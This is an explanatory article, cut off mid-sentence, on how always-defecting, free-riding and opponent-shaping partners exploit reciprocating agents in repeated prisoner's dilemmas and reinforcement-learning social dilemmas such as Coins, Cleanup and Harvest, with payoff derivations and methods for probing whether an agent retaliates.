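# How defecting and shaping partners exploit AI agents that learned to reciprocate

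## Repeated dilemmas, reciprocity and the partners that exploit it

Conditional cooperation, or reciprocity, means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. Economists and biologists have long studied it in people and animals. AI researchers have since built software agents that reciprocate, some with a hand-written rule for switching between cooperation and defection, others that learn when to switch. Such an agent may do well with the partners it trained with but then meet a co-player (any other agent in the same game) that always defects, free-rides on a group's work, or acts to steer what the agent learns. Sometimes the reciprocator keeps cooperating while the co-player exploits it. In other cases cooperation collapses and everybody loses. The reciprocator's payoff falls either way, so we cannot tell from that payoff alone which outcome occurred.

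### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, give the conventional payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T = 5, for defecting on a cooperator), reward (R = 3, for mutual cooperation), punishment (P = 1, for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0, for cooperating with a defector). A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

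Repetition changes the players' incentives because a move can then reward or punish what the other player did earlier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out. The best-known strategy that does so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a partner that always cooperates earns 3 a round. One that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, and one that alternates, starting with defection, earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5.

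Whether cooperation is the best reply depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose another round follows each round with probability w. Steady cooperation then has an expected total of 3/(1 − w), constant defection 5 + w/(1 − w), and alternation 5/(1 − w²). Cooperation does at least as well as constant defection once w reaches 1/2, and at least as well as alternation once w reaches 2/3, so it is a best reply only when w is at least 2/3. Cooperation is harder to sustain when both players know in advance which round is the last, because no one can punish a defection in that round.

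The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with two computer tournaments around 1980, in which each program played a long repeated game against every other. Tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod put this down to four properties:

- nice: it is never the first to defect;
- provocable: it answers defection with defection;
- forgiving: it returns to cooperation when its partner does;
- clear: its partner can easily work out how it will respond.

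Eccles, Hughes and colleagues later adopted the four properties as design principles for learning agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019). Only provocability protects an agent against exploitation. Niceness lets a defector exploit the agent's initial cooperation, forgiveness can let it do so again, and clarity lets a partner predict the agent's responses and plan around them.

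Tit-for-tat's tournament victories are weaker evidence of its strength than their fame suggests. The tournaments ranked programs by total points, and tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any single pairing, so it won none of its pairings in the first tournament. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from that tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these 756,756 hypothetical tournaments, and another entry won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%, however, so their collective success depended much less on the format than tit-for-tat's did. These results come from a particular set of opponents, and they are little evidence of how a reciprocator would fare with a partner built or trained to exploit it.

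### Learning agents and sequential dilemmas

Most of the agents discussed here use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) to get more reward. In self-play, it trains against copies of itself. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating its co-players as a fixed part of the environment, even when they are learning too. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used naive learners in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and described the assumption of a fixed environment as a form of bounded rationality, since such agents do not reason about one another's learning.

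A frozen policy has fixed weights, the numbers in a neural network that training sets. An adapting policy keeps changing, either through further training or, within a single episode, through its memory of the game. A trained network with frozen weights can still respond to its partner if it has a memory, just as tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule but its moves depend on what its partner did.

In the payoff table cooperation is a single move. Sharing a fishery takes months of restraint, and no one cast of the net amounts to defection. Leibo and colleagues therefore attached the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. Their starting point is a Markov game, a game with changing states in which the players' joint actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The analyst picks one set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count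 as defecting, plays them against each other, and enters their long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some states, the entries satisfy

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The third inequality makes mutual cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is the "greed" condition, under which defecting on a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. P > S is the "fear" condition, under which mutual defection is better than cooperating with a defector. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 satisfy all five inequalities. Because cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, the analyst has to set thresholds for which policies count as cooperating or defecting, and some policies will be neither. In Gathering, a fruit-collecting game from the same paper, the measure was how often an agent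 fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival from play.

For more than two players, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) replaced the payoff table with a comparison of what cooperators and defectors earn at each number of cooperators, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In a social dilemma, each player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a player who cooperates while the others defect. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when cooperators are few (fear), when they are many (greed), or in both cases.

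Three such games recur in this research. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced Coins, in which two players collect coins on a 5 × 5 board. The coins come in two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained by selfish self-play took every coin they could reach, which left both with about zero points. Agents rewarded with the sum of both players' points learned to take only their own colour, and a defector could then exploit them. The rules vary between papers. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), the penalty is 1 point, equal to the taker's gain, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

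In Cleanup, a public goods game, individuals must give something up to produce a benefit the whole group shares. In the version that Hughes and colleagues describe, five players collect apples worth 1 point each from a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, which earns no points, before anyone can collect apples.

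Harvest also has apples, but its dilemma is whether to hold back from picking them. An apple is more likely to regrow when more uncollected apples are near it. The chance per step is 5% with three or more neighbours, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If players strip a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. In both games, a player can also fine another with a beam that takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target. Eccles and colleagues trained agents that learned to reciprocate in both games.

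### Three kinds of exploiting partner

The simplest exploiting partner is one that always defects. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for agents that learn in groups, includes one for the game Coins, scripted to collect coins of every colour whatever the other player does. It also includes a partner that always cooperates, and the tested agent gets its highest possible score with this partner by defecting. A high score here is therefore a sign that the agent exploits cooperators, and an agent that appears to reciprocate in other tests may still exploit them.

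Defectors can also arise from ordinary training. Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed the policy of one player in the game Coins, making it a "teacher", and trained a selfish agent alongside it. The agent learned to exploit a teacher that always cooperated, but when the teacher reciprocated, the agent learned to cooperate and both players earned more.

A free-rider takes a group's shared benefit without doing its share of the work. In Cleanup, it stays in the apple field while others clean the river. As long as enough of them keep cleaning, the free-rider earns more reward than they do, and they cannot withhold the new apples from it alone. They can fine it or stop cleaning, but if they stop, everyone gets fewer apples. Hughes and colleagues created free-riders for their measurements by removing some agents' ability to clean.

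A shaper is harder to recognise than a defector because it may cooperate much of the time. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how a co-player learns or adapts. A naive learner shifts towards whatever behaviour currently earns it more reward, which depends on how its partner responds. A shaper may therefore accept a lower reward now if the learner's next policy will benefit the shaper more. In extortion, for instance, the shaper makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain. Shaping can also be defensive. The survey *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists influence over opponents' future policies among the ways agents can protect themselves from exploitation.

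### How to measure exploitation

We need to compare the reciprocator's payoff with its partner's, and with what it would have received under mutual cooperation and under mutual defection. Adding up the table's payoffs over 200 rounds shows why one of these comparisons is not enough.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two cooperators | 600 | 600 |
| Two defectors | 200 | 200 |
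| Unconditional cooperator, unconditional defector | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tit-for-tat, unconditional defector | 199 | 204 |

The defector exploits the unconditional cooperator, earning 1,000 points because the cooperator keeps cooperating when it would have been better off defecting. Against tit-for-tat, the same defector earns 5 points in the first round and only the mutual-defection payoff in each later round. Both agents end up about 400 points below what they would have earned from mutual cooperation. This is a breakdown of cooperation, with a small exploitation at the start. Counting wins would hide this difference, because the defector outscores its partner in both pairings.

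Comparing an agent's payoff with that of mutual defection matters most when its partner is a shaper. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, in which two naive learners averaged −1.98 per step, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. When a naive learner played against LOLA, a shaping method whose updates account for the partner's own learning, the naive learner averaged −1.52 and LOLA −1.30. The naive learner earned less than LOLA but more than it did with another naive learner, so an agent can get the worse side of an unequal arrangement and still have no reason to abandon it.

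Lerer and Peysakhovich turned some of these comparisons into standard scores. Safety is what a policy earns against a defector minus what a defector earns against another defector. SelfMatch is what the policy earns with its own copy. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the policy than by defecting on it. In Coins, they scored a policy that always cooperates, one that always defects, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a reciprocator that defects for a while once its partner's estimated gains from cheating pass a threshold.

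| Policy in Coins | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The Safety score doesn't include the partner's payoff, but we can recover some of it from the other columns. Two defectors earn 2 each, so the pure cooperator must have scored −56 against a defector, and the defector 109. Against a defector, amTFT scored −14. If a cooperating partner earns roughly what amTFT earns with its own copy, the defector probably earned about 30. That is far below the 68 of mutual cooperation, so defecting was a poor choice, but it is well above the 2 that a defector earns against another defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe amTFT as avoiding exploitation by defectors, which seems slightly generous. It removed most of the defector's advantage but still lost something to it, so exploitation and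 breakdown can occur together in a game of many steps.

Groups need further measures because a free-rider has several co-players. Hughes and colleagues track the group's collective return and how equally rewards are shared among its members. Free-riding on a group that keeps cooperating should leave the return fairly high and the rewards unequal, whereas a breakdown in cooperation lowers everyone's reward. In Harvest, however, some groups preserved their apples but lost much of their reward to fining, so a low return is evidence of breakdown only if the apples are also gone.

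## What agents learn from cooperative peers

A high collective return and an even split of rewards show that a group's members cooperate with one another, but they are much weaker evidence of what any member would do if a co-player began to defect. As long as nobody defects, an agent that would retaliate behaves exactly like one that always cooperates. Training among cooperative peers therefore does little to teach an agent to retaliate, or to preserve that tendency in an agent that already has it.

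This is easy to see in policies that depend only on the last round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such policy, and the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also use policies of this form. Lerer and Peysakhovich list two more that can maintain cooperation: grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or 0. The table gives the next move of each (C for cooperate, D for defect), with the unconditional cooperator for comparison.

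| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C | C | C | C |
| Only the partner defected | D | D | D | C |
| Only the agent defected | C | D | D | C |
| Both defected | D | D | C | C |

If all four open with cooperation and never make a mistake, they only ever use the top row, where they are identical.

### The fading learning signal

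How much an agent learns about the other rows depends on the learning signal, which Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) calculate exactly for a simpler policy in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. The policy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the policy reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that ignores what its partner does. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. The learner uses gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes to p and q in the direction that raises its long-run payoff fastest.

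Let r₁ be the learner's reciprocity, r₂ its partner's, and x₂ the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates. A little algebra turns Wolfe and Plotkin's two equations into

signal for p = x₂ × (b·r₂ − c) / (1 − r₁r₂)

signal for q = (1 − x₂) × (b·r₂ − c) / (1 − r₁r₂).

Both signals contain the same fraction. Its numerator is the net return on one more act of cooperation, in which the learner gives up c and gets back b·r₂ through the partner's response. The denominator accounts for the two reciprocators repeatedly responding to changes in each other's behaviour. The signals differ only because the partner cooperates and defects at different rates. If the partner defects in 1% of rounds, the signal about how to answer defection is 1/99 as large as the signal about how to answer cooperation. If the partner never defects, the signal about how to answer defection is zero, and the learner's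 payoff does not depend on q.

The sign matters as well as the size. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the values in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations, a learner with p = 0.99 and q = 0.19 receives these signals from three partners:

| Partner | Partner cooperates in | Signal for p | Signal for q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always defects | 0% of rounds | 0 | −0.50 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | −0.50 | 0 |
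| Same policy as the learner | 95% | +0.79 | +0.04 |

An agent learns to retaliate only from playing against defectors. Playing against an unconditional cooperator teaches it to defect on cooperators and nothing about how to respond to defectors. Playing against a reciprocator mostly teaches it to return cooperation. The little it learns about responding to defection favours forgiveness, because retaliating against a reciprocator provokes more retaliation. Steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat in a long game, so an agent can learn to cooperate perfectly with a reciprocator without learning to reciprocate.

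Most reinforcement learning agents estimate these signals from experience, so they get no estimate for a situation that never occurs. A neural network's response to that situation may still change, because training on other situations changes the same weights, but no reward corrects the change. Random exploration helps a little by producing an occasional defection.

Cooperation is also hard to reach. When Lerer and Peysakhovich used self-play to train policies that respond only to the previous round, the agents failed to find any of the strategies that maintain cooperation, even under very favourable payoffs. Designers can expose an agent to defection by training it against its own past versions or against varied partners. Without such training, the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) collapsed to mutual defection. An agent that learned to retaliate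 this way could still stop doing so if it kept training only with cooperators.

### Neutral drift towards unconditional cooperation

Evolutionary game theorists found the same weakness in populations where successful strategies spread through reproduction or imitation. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and assume games so long that the first round doesn't count. Suppose a share x of the population always defects and the rest either play tit-for-tat or always cooperate. Both kinds of cooperator earn 3 a round with each other. With a defector, tit-for-tat earns 1 and the unconditional cooperator 0. Their average payoffs are

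tit-for-tat: 3 − 2x

always cooperate: 3 − 3x.

The advantage of retaliating, in points per round, exactly equals the fraction of the population that defects. It is 0.1 when a tenth defects, 0.01 when a hundredth does, and zero when nobody does. Without defectors, selection favours neither strategy, and their shares of the population change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

The drift does no visible harm until a defector appears. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) explains that unconditional cooperators can become common among tit-for-tat players by chance alone, and that defectors can invade once the unconditional cooperators' share of the population passes some threshold. With Toupo and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold is one half, because a lone defector earns 5 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each tit-for-tat player,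 while everyone else earns 3.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better than any rare newcomer. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) stated their finding in their title, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) credit Selten and Hammerstein with showing that no strategy in the game is evolutionarily stable. They explain that cooperation fails through indirect invasion, in which a newcomer that does equally well can spread by chance and make it possible for another strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself. When the game is long enough and strategies are unrestricted, every equilibrium is open to some such sequence, so more sophisticated reciprocity would not solve the problem.

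Tit-for-tat does even worse if keeping track of the partner's moves lowers its payoff by a small amount k each round. It then earns 3 − k − 2x and beats unconditional cooperation only when x is greater than k. With fewer defectors than that, selection removes it. Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they fall into a cycle of retaliation, and over a long game with occasional errors they average only 2.25 points a round. An unconditional cooperator paired with tit-for-tat doesn't retaliate after a mistake and earns close to 3. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, unconditional cooperators easily invade a tit-for-tat population for this reason.

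Models give different results for how often a population lacks retaliators. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that finite populations cycle from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. These populations could spend nearly all their time near tit-for-tat, so a population can be vulnerable to drift and still have retaliators most of the time. In their 2007 model, which had the same three strategies but let players make mistakes, large populations with rare mutations ended up always defecting.

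According to Imhof and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift resists the drift because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by mistake, it earns 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators then earn less than it does and cannot spread by chance. This exploitation makes it an awkward remedy for anyone designing a cooperative agent. It also protects poorly against constant defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round.

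Wolfe and Plotkin provide the best evidence that reciprocity can last among purely selfish learners. They simulated 2,500 agents, each updating p and q against the whole population. When all the agents learned at the same rate, they converged on constant defection. When the rates varied, the population settled near generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives a fixed share of defections. Both populations at first became less forgiving, but in the one with varied rates, slow learners that started out highly reciprocal stayed that way long enough for reciprocity to become advantageous again.

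If the population's average q rises above 1 − c/b, some agents can gain by defecting on forgiving partners, and the others respond by becoming less forgiving. The agents therefore keep giving one another some reason to retaliate. Wolfe and Plotkin randomly disturbed settled populations in 500 simulations for each condition. Populations with varied learning rates always recovered their high reciprocity, while those with a single rate never did.

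The cooperation that lasts here is still easy to exploit. With c/b = 0.5, generous tit-for-tat forgives about half of all defections. Against a constant defector, it would lose about 0.25 points a round, while the defector would gain about 0.5, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. The population retaliates enough to make defection no more profitable than cooperation, but not enough to protect an agent from exploitation.

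### Innovators and imitators

Eccles and colleagues studied reciprocity in games where agents have to learn both how to cooperate and when. They trained two types of agent together. An innovator is selfish and learns only from the game's own rewards. An imitator also gets a reward for being as nice as the innovator. The game Coins had one of each, while Cleanup and Harvest each had one innovator and four imitators.

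The imitator's extra reward is

r_int = −(N(T_im) − N(T_inv))²,

where T_im and T_inv are the recent histories of the imitator and the innovator, and N scores how nice each has been. The reward is highest, at zero, when the two scores match. A tuned weight sets how much it counts relative to points from the game.

In the simpler version of the imitator, the researchers defined niceness by hand. In Coins, an agent lost a point of niceness for each coin it took of the other player's colour. In Cleanup, it gained a point each time it removed waste. In Harvest, niceness depended on how many other apples were close to the one an agent picked, up to three, because an isolated apple is less likely to grow back. The weight of each action fell by 5% a step, halving in about 14 steps, which lets an imitator forgive earlier selfish actions.

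The other version learns what niceness is. Its "niceness network" estimates how much the innovator's action a in state s changes the imitator's expected future reward:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V is the reward the imitator can expect in that state, and Q is the reward it can expect once the innovator has taken that action. An action that helps the imitator has a positive score, and one that harms it has a negative score. N is the sum of these scores, again with older actions discounted. The imitator uses the same network to judge its own actions, which works only if the two agents have the same options and payoffs.

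The network learns only from what the innovator does, so its estimates are poor for actions the innovator rarely takes. Eccles and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the imitator's policy close to the innovator's. In Cleanup, this term alone did no better than selfish training, and the niceness reward without it gave inconsistent results across runs. The fading signal could be a problem here too, because the network gets fewer examples of harm as an innovator becomes nicer. In Coins, the network still distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones at the end of training, giving an average score over 100 episodes of −0.35 for taking the wrong coin and about zero for taking one's own. But cooperation in Coins was never close to perfect, so the network probably kept getting examples of harm.

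Both kinds of imitator led to better outcomes than selfish training in all three games. In Coins, total rewards rose and the players took more coins of their own colour. The result still fell short of Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT. Eccles and colleagues attribute this gap to amTFT's clearer response to defection, as it switches between two fixed policies while an imitator adjusts gradually.

In Cleanup, the innovator and imitators together collected far more apples and removed more waste than selfish agents did. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. To check who was influencing whom, the researchers trained another network to predict the agents' actions and measured how strongly it linked one agent to another. With hand-defined niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators measured 0.97, against 0.30 in the other direction. With learned niceness,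 the figures were 0.35 and 0.21. Selfish agents scored 0.27 with one another, so the evidence for imitation is much stronger when niceness is defined by hand.

Progress in Harvest was less direct. As the agents got better at collecting apples, they began to strip the patches early, just as selfish agents did. The groups with imitators later recovered, and their collective return and sustainability score both rose. This score is the average point in the episode at which the agents picked their apples, with 0.5 for perfectly steady picking. Selfish agents reached only about 0.1. Even after training, a group with niceness-network imitators came fairly close to exhausting the apples. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity may improve the learning signal, because each agent's choices then matter more to the others. If so, an agent may learn reciprocity best when cooperation is close to failing.

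In a further test in Cleanup, the researchers took an innovator that had become prosocial alongside four imitators, placed several copies of it in a group without imitators, and let them continue learning. Contributions and collective reward quickly fell. The innovator had cooperated because its partners made cooperation rewarding, and its copies unlearned cooperation as they trained without imitators.

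This is good evidence that cooperation learned from reciprocators can disappear without them. It doesn't show that reciprocity itself disappears, because the innovators were selfish learners who were never rewarded for matching anyone. One could test that by training imitators among steady cooperators and then introducing a defector. Eccles and colleagues report no trial of an imitator against a fixed defector, in the paper or its appendix. It remains unknown how much an imitator would lose to such a partner or how soon it would respond.

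The formula suggests that imitators would copy a selfish innovator, because it penalises them as much for being nicer than the innovator as for being less nice. In Coins, this would amount to ordinary retaliation. In Cleanup, if the innovator never cleans, each imitator gets its highest matching reward by never cleaning either, although it also loses apples when the river fills with waste. Whether imitators would stop cleaning depends on the weight of the matching reward. If they did, cooperation would break down, which would hurt the innovator too.

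### Probing an agent with defections

To tell a reciprocator from an agent that merely cooperates, a tester has to defect on it. A short script is enough for the four last-round policies. The partner cooperates except in rounds 3 and 6:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always cooperates | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
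| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |

Round 4 identifies the unconditional cooperator. Round 5 shows whether the agent returns to cooperation when its partner does, and round 7 separates grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift. If the agent sometimes acts at random, the tester needs many repetitions and a matching set of games in which the partner never defects, to tell a response to defection from ordinary variation. A longer run of defections lets the tester measure the detection delay, which is the number of rounds the agent keeps cooperating after its partner starts defecting.

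In a sequential dilemma, the tester scripts how the partner behaves over time. In Coins, for example, the partner could take only coins of its own colour for 100 steps and then start taking every coin. The useful measurement is the change in how often the agent takes the partner's coins, rather than the agent's total score.

Selfish agents and reciprocators both defect against a defector, so a test needs cooperative partners to tell them apart. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes both kinds of partner, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 scripted opponents so that every language model faces the same behaviour. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small language model trained with a method called Advantage Alignment cooperated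 with copies of itself and with a constant cooperator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but defected against a constant defector, as we would expect from a reciprocator. However, testing an agent against a partner that defects from the start doesn't show how it responds when a cooperative partner changes its behaviour.

Some language models do seem to respond when a partner changes its behavior. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against 240 established strategies and found that they retaliated against defection and adapted quickly when an opponent switched strategy mid-game. A tester therefore has to check whether each cooperative agent responds to defection.

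The tester should freeze the agent's weights during the probe, because an agent that is still learning might acquire the response from the test itself. One probe is not enough for an agent that will keep learning after release. The tester could save a copy, train the original among cooperators, and then test both with the same script. If the original retaliates less than the saved copy, it has begun to drift towards unconditional cooperation, even if its scores with its peers have not changed.

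## Defectors against a reciprocator in two-player games

A partner that always defects gains from a reciprocator only while the reciprocator keeps cooperating. The gain therefore depends on how quickly the reciprocator detects defection and how readily it forgives. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate both effects exactly. In more complex games, no single move counts as a defection, so an agent must first work out what its partner is doing, and it can lose a lot by getting this wrong.

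### The cost of a slow response

Over 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat earns 99 points against a permanent defector, which earns 104. Now suppose a slower reciprocator cooperates for k rounds before it responds. The scores become

reciprocator: 100 − k

defector: 100 + 4k.

For each extra round the reciprocator takes to react, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 4. With a delay of k rounds, the defector scores 100 + 4k. Two cooperators would have earned 300 each, so constant defection beats mutual cooperation only if the delay is longer than 50 rounds. In a game of any length, constant defection pays off only if the reciprocator takes more than half the game to react. With a delay of 10 rounds, the reciprocator scores 90 and the defector 140, so the defector has exploited its partner but earned less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

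A partner can do better than a permanent defector by cooperating until the last k rounds, where k is the reciprocator's delay, and then defecting. The reciprocator has no time to respond, so the partner earns 300 + 2k and the reciprocator earns 300 − 3k, or 320 and 270 when the delay is 10 rounds. The partner gains however short the delay is, as long as it knows when the game will end. Even tit-for-tat loses 3 points to a partner that defects in the final round.

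Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) prove in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that in any symmetric game with two actions, a partner's total lead over tit-for-tat never exceeds the largest payoff difference in a single round, which is 5 here. This holds even if the partner knows tit-for-tat's rule and plans the whole game around it.

The proof is short. Give defection a score f of 5 and cooperation a score of 0. The partner's lead in any round is then the score of its own move minus the score of tit-for-tat's move. Since tit-for-tat's move is always the partner's previous one, the total lead after n rounds is

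[f(x₁) − f(C)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(C),

where x₁ to xₙ are the partner's moves and C is tit-for-tat's opening cooperation. Everything cancels except the last move and the first, so the lead is 5 if the partner has just defected and 0 if it has just cooperated. An agent that copies its partner k rounds late leaves k moves uncancelled, and the limit rises to 5k. The permanent defector above reaches exactly that limit.

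The theorem limits exploitation but doesn't prevent cooperation from breaking down, and it holds only for some games. The cancelling works only if each action has a fixed score of this kind, which is true of exact potential games. These include every symmetric game with two actions and some standard models of public goods and price competition. According to *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021), tit-for-tat forces both players to the same long-run payoff in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game.

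In other games, copying can leave a player far behind its partner. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the partner cycles through A, B and C while tit-for-tat follows one step behind. In every three rounds, the partner loses 1 point, gains 10 and loses 1 again, for a net gain of 8. Tit-for-tat gains nothing, so the gap grows for as long as they play. A designer therefore can't assume that copying a partner's moves is safe in a game with many actions.

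These limits apply to a single partner that stays for the whole game. If tit-for-tat meets 100 strangers for one round each and they all defect, each stranger earns 5 points and tit-for-tat earns nothing. Language models seem to cooperate less when partners change. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, and that the cooperation they sustained through repetition fell drastically when co-players varied.

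### The cost of forgiveness

Forgiveness keeps accidental defections from setting off cycles of retaliation, but a partner can exploit it. Suppose an agent plays generous tit-for-tat, forgiving each defection with probability q, and its partner alternates between cooperating and defecting.

Whenever the partner defects, the agent is responding to the cooperation of the round before, so it cooperates and the partner earns 5. Whenever the partner cooperates, the agent is responding to a defection. It cooperates with probability q, and the partner earns 3q on average. Over a long game the partner therefore averages

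(5 + 3q) / 2

points a round. This is more than the 3 points of mutual cooperation once q is greater than 1/3. The agent itself averages (5 − 2q)/2. The table compares this partner with one that always defects.

| Share of defections forgiven | Alternating partner | Agent paired with it | Constant defector | Agent paired with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One third | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
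| Half | 3.25 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| All | 4.00 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Constant defection earns more than cooperation only when the agent forgives more than 50% of defections, and more than alternation only when it forgives more than 60%. A tester who used only constant defectors could therefore pass an agent that forgives 40% of defections, because a constant defector would average only 2.6 against it. A partner that alternated between cooperating and defecting would average 3.1 and leave the agent with 2.1.

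Predictable forgiveness can be worse than random forgiveness. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round to the agent's 1.5. Duersch and colleagues exclude this strategy, along with win-stay, lose-shift, from the rules their guarantee covers. A reciprocator that responds slowly loses a fixed number of points each time its partner turns to defection, while one that forgives too much keeps losing points for as long as the game lasts.

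### Early methods for detecting defection

In 2017 and 2018, several researchers built reciprocators for games in which cooperating takes a series of actions. Their agents had one policy for cooperating, another for defecting, and a hand-written rule for choosing between them. The methods differ mainly in what counts as evidence of defection.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), checks each of the partner's actions against the one the cooperative policy recommends. When the two differ, amTFT simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations begin with the partner's real action and half with the recommended one, with both players cooperating afterward. The difference in the partner's average reward is the gain from that one action. amTFT adds these gains to a running total, called a debit, so that small acts of cheating eventually count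 as much as a large one.

When the debit passes a threshold, amTFT defects for enough steps to make the partner lose more than it gained. It then clears the debit and goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime. A higher threshold tolerates more error in the simulations but lets the partner gain more before punishment starts.

In Coins, amTFT scored −14 against a defector. The defector scored 32, compared with 65 for a partner that cooperated with amTFT. amTFT loses points partly because it automatically returns to cooperation after each punishment, which lets a permanent defector exploit it again. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last, which would reduce the damage.

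They also tried a form of grim trigger, which defects permanently once its partner departs from the expected action. It lost nothing to a defector but earned only 2 points with its own copy, while amTFT earned 63 with its own. Two cooperative agents often choose different actions with the same result, such as different routes to a coin. This agent treated every difference as a defection, so its faster detection also led it to punish cooperators.

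amTFT needs to see its partner's actions and to simulate their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose a method that needs neither when it plays. Their agent looks only at its own rewards. If its total so far is above a threshold it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The threshold is

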